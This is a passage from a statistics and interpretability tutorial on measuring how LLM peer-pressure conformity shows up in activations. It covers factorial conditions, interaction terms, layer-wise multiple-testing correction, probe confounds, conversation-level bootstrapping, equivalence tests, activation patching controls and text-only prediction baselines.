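| No peer | 0.20 | |
| Frozen text credited to a human | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Same frozen text credited to a model | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Live peer credited as a model | 1.55 | 0.05 |

The step of 0.90 is far above the noise floor, but it has at least three possible causes. The focal model has now read an argument for a wrong answer, the prompt says that a human wrote the argument, and the prompt is longer. For example, the content might account for 0.80 of the step and the human label for 0.10, or the other way round.

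*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) includes the condition that would divide this step, a text with no stated speaker. In its experiment, a model answered the same question twice and, in between, read a block of text asserting an answer. The asserted answer, its position and the number of repetitions stayed fixed, and only the apparent speaker changed. If the unattributed text about the pipes scored 0.95, then 0.75 of the step would have occurred without any stated speaker, and naming a human would have added 0.15.

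The step of 0.40 is easier to interpret because the peer's messages are identical and only the label differs. It measures the model label against the human label, so it doesn't show how either compares with no label. It also includes any effect that works through the focal model's replies, such as conceding more readily to an AI.

The step of 0.05 is no larger than the noise floor and could have come from rounding, so it doesn't show whether responsiveness has an effect. The step could combine two larger effects that nearly cancel. For example, a live peer's more precise objections might raise the score by 0.35, while the misplaced remarks in the frozen transcript raise it by 0.30. The step could also be small because the model label had already pushed the score close to its maximum.

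### What further conditions allow

A role swap is easiest to add to the frozen conditions, because the researcher can move the text between roles without asking a live peer to work in an unusual format. Each added condition allows a comparison that the original four don't.

| Added condition | New contrast | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler of equal length, credited to a human | Frozen human-labeled text minus filler | Content, with length and label fixed |
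| Frozen text with no stated author | Human-labeled text minus unattributed text | Human attribution, with content fixed |
| Frozen model-labeled text in another role | One role minus the other | Role, with text and label fixed |
| Frozen human-labeled text in that other role as well | Label effect in one role minus label effect in the other | Whether role and label alter each other's effects |
| Live peer credited as a human | Responsiveness effect under one label minus that under the other | Whether responsiveness and label alter each other's effects |

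The role swap still needs the ordinary-word control, since almost any edit to a prompt moves the activations somewhat.

Fully crossing responsiveness, label and role takes eight conditions. Running only four would take less work but leave some effects mixed together. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models with 16 of the 32 possible combinations of five design choices. These combinations were chosen to separate the effects of single choices and pairs from one another, but each single effect remained mixed with the joint effect of the other four choices. The paper warns that a small measured effect could therefore be two large effects with opposite signs that nearly cancel.

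Halving the design does more damage when there are only three choices. The four remaining conditions might be live/model/user, live/human/assistant, frozen/model/assistant and frozen/human/user. Comparing the live pair with the frozen pair would then mix the effect of responsiveness with the interaction between label and role, and no analysis of those four conditions could separate them.

### When causes combine

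The three steps in the example add up to 1.35, the whole difference between the live run and the baseline. The steps always add up to the whole difference, whatever the numbers, because each middle condition is added in one step and subtracted in the next. The sum is therefore not evidence that the causes act separately.

Effects measured separately often don't add up to the combined effect. When Batra and colleagues split peer messages into answer and reasoning, the two effects on Qwen3.5-9B's answer margin added up to almost exactly the effect of the full message, but their sum was 0.69 logits too low in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.43 logits too high in Gemma-4-E4B. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) found a similar interaction between role and the number of peers who were wrong. Patching activations to undo peer pressure had large effects under assistant-role framing once two of the four peers were wrong,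 but under user-role framing only when nearly all were.

To check for this in her own study, the researcher adds the live peer credited as a human and computes

I = (live model − frozen model) − (live human-labeled − frozen human-labeled)

The first bracket is the effect of responsiveness under the model label, and the second is the same effect under the human label. If responsiveness adds the same amount under both labels, I is zero. Suppose the new condition scores 1.45, another invented number.

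| | Frozen | Live | Effect of responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited to a human | 1.10 | 1.45 | 0.35 |
| Credited to a model | 1.50 | 1.55 | 0.05 |
| Effect of the model label | 0.40 | 0.10 | |

Here I = 0.05 − 0.35 = −0.30. In the original sequence, the researcher changed the label first and assigned 0.40 to the label and 0.05 to responsiveness. If she had switched to a live peer first, she would have assigned 0.35 to responsiveness and 0.10 to the label. Both orders start at 1.10 and end at 1.55, so neither division is more correct. If the score in the new condition had been 1.15, I would be zero and both orders would give the same division.

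Any effect that adds the same amount under both labels cancels out of I. For example, if misplaced remarks raise the frozen scores by 0.10 under either label, I does not change. This requires the replayed messages to match those in the live runs. The live human-labeled runs contain new peer messages, because the focal model may write differently to a supposed human. To compute I, the researcher should therefore freeze the messages from each set of live runs and replay them under their original label. Replaying both sets under both labels also lets her estimate the label effect on identical text. The human label is false for every message here, so the checks on label credibility apply.

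The size of I, and even whether it is zero, can depend on the scale. Suppose responsiveness raises the log odds of "uncertain" from 0 to 2 in one pair of conditions and from 2 to 4 in another. Both increases are 2, so I is zero on the log-odds scale. In probabilities, the increase is from 0.50 to 0.88 in the first pair but only from 0.88 to 0.98 in the second, so I is no longer zero. An interaction that occurs only near the top of a scale may reflect the scale rather than how the focal model combines the two causes. Repeating the experiment with a milder argument from the peer would help, because the scores would then have room to rise.

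Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects. If the four means vary independently and equally, I has twice the variance of one simple difference, so the same precision requires twice as many conversations. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 405 such differences of differences, and only 12 remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

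### Position and layer

The main result comes from the activations at the last token of the final question, which is identical across conditions. Activations at earlier positions in the conversation can also show when a difference arises, if those positions correspond across conditions. For this purpose, *REVEAL* (2026) replays recorded transcripts through a model and reads the activations at three landmarks: the end of the previous response, the boundary between the new input and the response, and the end of the current response. It locates these spans separately in each model's tokens.

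The landmark can determine whether an effect is visible. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* reports two models in which assistant text was distinguishable only at the last token of the prompt; a measurement on the message itself showed no difference. Edits to four of the study's configurations worked mainly at the tokens that close a message, and before the last third of the layers. Researchers can record several landmarks but should name one as the main read-out before looking at the results.

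She should also choose the layers in advance. If she tests 32 layers separately at the usual 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. The real chance is lower because neighboring layers have similar activations, but picking the layer with the largest difference still exaggerates the effect.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of tests found brain regions that appeared to respond. The paper deliberately repeats the error with BERT, an older language model, after setting its weights at random. Some components of its activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment.

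*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) avoids choosing a best layer by averaging results over the layers between 40% and 80% of a model's depth, which are layers 13 to 25 in a 32-layer model. Activations tend to grow with depth, so the researcher should divide the projections at each layer by their usual spread before averaging them, then run one test on the average.

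If she also wants to say which layers differ, she can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings. She sorts the p-values of the m layers from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 k / m

She then accepts the first k layers. With 32 layers, if she accepts only one, its p-value must be about 0.0016 or less. Batra and colleagues used this correction. When they screened many candidates, they selected them on half of the questions and confirmed them on the other half.

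### Choosing a measure

The four common measures detect different changes, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong.

| Measure | What it detects | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto a fixed direction | A rise or fall in one property | Misses changes at right angles to the direction |
| Vector distance | A change in any direction | Has no sign and is positive even for pure noise |
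| Probe score given as a probability | How strongly a classifier assigns a label | Barely moves near 0 and 1 |
| Representational similarity | A change in which texts the model represents as alike | Needs many test texts and can miss a shift common to all of them |

Projection suits the pipes example because the hypothesis is about a rise in uncertainty. If the researcher also reports the distance between the condition means, she can't simply compare it with zero, because chance alone makes it positive. Suppose two conditions do not truly differ, and the difference between their means has a standard error of 0.01 in each of 4,096 components. The distance would still be about 0.01 × √4096 = 0.64.

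*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* avoids this by comparing difference vectors from texts with different wording. The researcher can do something similar by splitting her conversations in half and computing the mean difference in each half, d₁ and d₂. Noise that is independent between the halves adds nothing on average to the dot product d₁ · d₂, so the dot product estimates the squared length of the real difference. If there is no real difference, the dot product varies around zero.

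### Fitting the direction on separate data

If the researcher fitted her direction to separate live runs from no-peer runs, the direction would be certain to show a difference between them and would mix together all the causes of that difference. She should fit it on other prompts and then leave it unchanged.

Separate data are not enough to distinguish two properties that usually occur together. Lu examined activation directions that are supposed to indicate whether a model's answer is correct. Models tend to believe their correct answers, so such a direction might indicate belief instead. Lu therefore sorted answers into four groups by whether they were correct and whether the model endorsed them when asked afterwards. Lu took the activations from the end of each answer, before the model was asked whether it endorsed the answer.

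| | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A | B |
| Wrong | C | D |

With μ as the average activation of a group, three directions are possible:

usual contrast = μ_A − μ_D

self-judgment = ½ [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

correctness = ½ [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

The usual contrast is the sum of the other two. Correctness and belief both change in it, as they do in the step of 0.90, so only the groups in which they disagree can separate them.

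Lu fitted the directions on mathematics questions and tested them on questions about film actors, then did the reverse. In all four models, the self-judgment direction still picked out the answers the model endorsed. The correctness direction's point estimate was worse than chance at ranking answers in every case. A probe labelled "correctness" would thus have measured mostly belief on a new subject.

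The researcher can build her fitting prompts on the same plan. Some should express certainty and others uncertainty, and each kind should appear both with and without a contradicting message. Otherwise her "uncertainty" direction may respond to contradiction, which the peer supplies in three of her four conditions. She can also run the whole analysis on a copy of the focal model with randomized weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this because some probes do well compared with guessing but no better than on an untrained network.

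### Counting conversations

Reading the score after each of six rounds in 100 conversations gives 600 values, but not 600 independent observations. A conversation that is uncertain in round four will probably be uncertain in round five. If ρ is the correlation between values from the same group and each group has m values, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.5, the 600 values are worth about 171.

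*The Granularity Gap* (2026) used 8,830 responses to only 350 prompts, which were reused across models and conditions. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of just 0.171, but with about 25 responses per prompt, the sample was worth about 1,716 independent responses. The paper's reported confidence intervals were therefore about 2.3 times too narrow. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) found that intervals for conversations between agents were about 1.5 times wider when it resampled whole combinations of partners instead of treating every conversation as independent.

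The researcher can get suitable intervals with a bootstrap that draws whole conversations:

1. Draw 100 conversations at random from the 100 recordings, allowing repeats.
2. For each one drawn, take its scores in every condition, including the replays that reuse its messages.
3. Recompute the three steps and I.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results for each quantity.

A live run and its replays should stay together because they share a problem and the peer's messages. If she records several conversations on each problem, she should draw whole problems and include every conversation on each, as Batra and colleagues did with their questions. Attention heads raise the same issue. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) notes that heads in one layer share their inputs, so counting each head as separate evidence overstates the result.

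### Showing that a difference vanished

Suppose the responsiveness step of 0.05 has a bootstrap standard error of 0.06. The 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.17, so the step is not statistically significant, but the researcher can't conclude that live and frozen peers have the same effect. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that a small enough test will fail to detect any difference.

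An equivalence test asks whether the difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one against a difference of +δ or more and the other against −δ or less. If both succeed at the 5% level, the 90% interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. In the example this interval is

0.05 ± 1.645 × 0.06, or about −0.05 to 0.15

The researcher could claim equivalence with a margin of 0.20, but the result would be inconclusive with a margin of 0.10. The margin should be the smallest difference that would matter to her question, and it should exceed the noise floor. To have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test with a margin of 0.10 when the true difference is zero, she would need a standard error of about 0.034, which requires roughly 310 conversations.

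*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that its data would support instead of choosing one. Here that would be 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.06, or about 0.15. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also uses such margins but cautions that they only rule out larger effects. Calling two conditions equivalent requires a reason, independent of the data, for treating differences below the margin as unimportant.

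Large samples create the opposite problem, because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *LatentPort* (2026) required its interactions to reach 0.02 nats as well as differ from zero. One interaction fell short of 0.02 nats even though its interval excluded zero. The paper reported that it had failed the preset criterion, but did not claim that it was zero. The researcher can apply the same two requirements to I.

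### Patching the difference into a control run

A difference that survives these tests may still have no influence on what the focal model does. To find out, the researcher can patch it into a run that lacks it. She starts with the label step, because the two conditions contain the same peer messages. Taking a human-labeled conversation as the control run, she pauses the model at a middle layer, at the last token of the final question, and changes the activation h to

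h′ = h + 0.40 v

where v is the uncertainty direction and 0.40 is the label difference at that layer. The later layers then continue from h′. If the model now gives a higher probability to "4.5 hours", or changes its answer more often, a shift of this size along v can affect behavior. She can also make the reverse edit, subtracting 0.40 v in model-labeled conversations, to see whether the effect goes away.

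Copying the entire activation from a model-labeled run would be a weaker test, because it would also carry over everything else that differs between the two runs. At the last layer, it would transfer the answer automatically, because the model computes its next token from that activation. Copying at an earlier layer would avoid this automatic transfer but would still carry over the other differences.

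As with the edits that test roles, any patch might disturb the model, so the comparison needs patches of equal size in random directions, h + 0.40 u, where u is a random vector of length one. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows that such patches can change the outcome themselves. In its Qwen model, the direction toward the intended answer had an effect of 0.612 on the outcome measure, and a random direction of the same size had an effect of 0.175. In its Llama model, a random direction changed the outcome by −0.316.

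*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) ran 32 random patches alongside each real one. If v had no special role, the real patch would have a larger effect than all 32 random patches only 1 time in 33, or about 3% of the time. The study also ran four patches that should change nothing, such as replacing an activation with itself. If one of these changes the answer, the patching program has a bug.

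Random directions can be a weak comparison, because most of them point where the model's activations vary little. *SteerCheck* (2026) adds two stricter comparisons. One draws random directions from the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most. The other reverses the sign of randomly chosen differences before averaging them, which keeps the data and the method but removes the link with the label. If v has no more effect than the directions from these comparisons, the result is not specific to uncertainty.

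*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) distinguishes matching a patch's total size across several tokens from matching its size at each token. A patch with lengths 3 and 4 at two tokens has a total length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and so does a control patch with lengths 5 and 0. But the control patch changes only the first token, so the researcher should match the length at each token.

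She should also ask an unrelated question with the same patch applied, to check that the patch has not simply impaired the model. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) included this check in its criterion. A patch had to change the gap between two answers by more than 1 nat when a constraint applied, and by no more than 1 nat when the researchers had removed the constraint.

A successful patch shows that the shift can change behavior, but not that it caused the original change of answer. The model may have reached that answer in the model-labeled runs by another route. A failed patch does not rule out a role for the shift, because models often have several pathways that can each produce the same behavior, and changing one may have no visible effect while the others still work.

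### What the transcript alone can predict

The researcher may also want to claim that activations reveal something about the interaction that the conversation does not. That claim needs a text-only baseline, in which a predictor is given only the transcript.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026) tested three tools for interpreting activations against such a baseline. They collected unexpected behaviors from language models, edited the prompts, and measured how often each behavior occurred in 30 responses before the edit and 30 after. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30.

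Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether a given edit would change a behavior. It always saw the transcript, and in three versions of the test it could also query a tool. One tool answered questions about activations, another described them in ordinary language, and the third broke them into labeled features. The table shows the AUROC for 1,294 predictions about Gemma (chance is 0.5).

| What the predictor could use | AUROC |
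|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and question-answering tool (activation oracle) | 0.810 |
| Transcript and descriptions (natural-language autoencoder) | 0.808 |
| Transcript and labeled features (sparse autoencoder) | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the model under study and with GPT-5.5 as the predictor. Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with two of the tools. The tools' descriptions did change between 10% and 16% of Opus's yes-or-no predictions, mostly toward "no effect", which made Opus less accurate about edits that had an effect and more accurate about edits that had none.

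The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. In one failure, Gemma filled in the streamer name "xqc" because it was the default value for a different tool in the prompt. The descriptions at that point referred to famous streamers, and Opus, which had predicted correctly from the transcript, wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

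This doesn't show that activations contain no further information. Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations. They excluded steering and patching because these interventions come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. They also gave Opus general-purpose tools rather than a direction fitted to the property in question. Similar tools have helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide a particular quirk.

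For the pipes, the researcher can use a predictor to estimate, from the transcript up to the final question, how likely the focal model is to abandon "2 hours". She then adds the uncertainty score to the predictor's inputs and compares the two AUROCs on conversations she did not use for fitting. The transcripts must include the author labels and roles, since the focal model receives those too. If adding the score doesn't improve the AUROC, the score may still describe how the model's state changes between conditions, but she can't claim that it improves on predictions made from the transcript alone.
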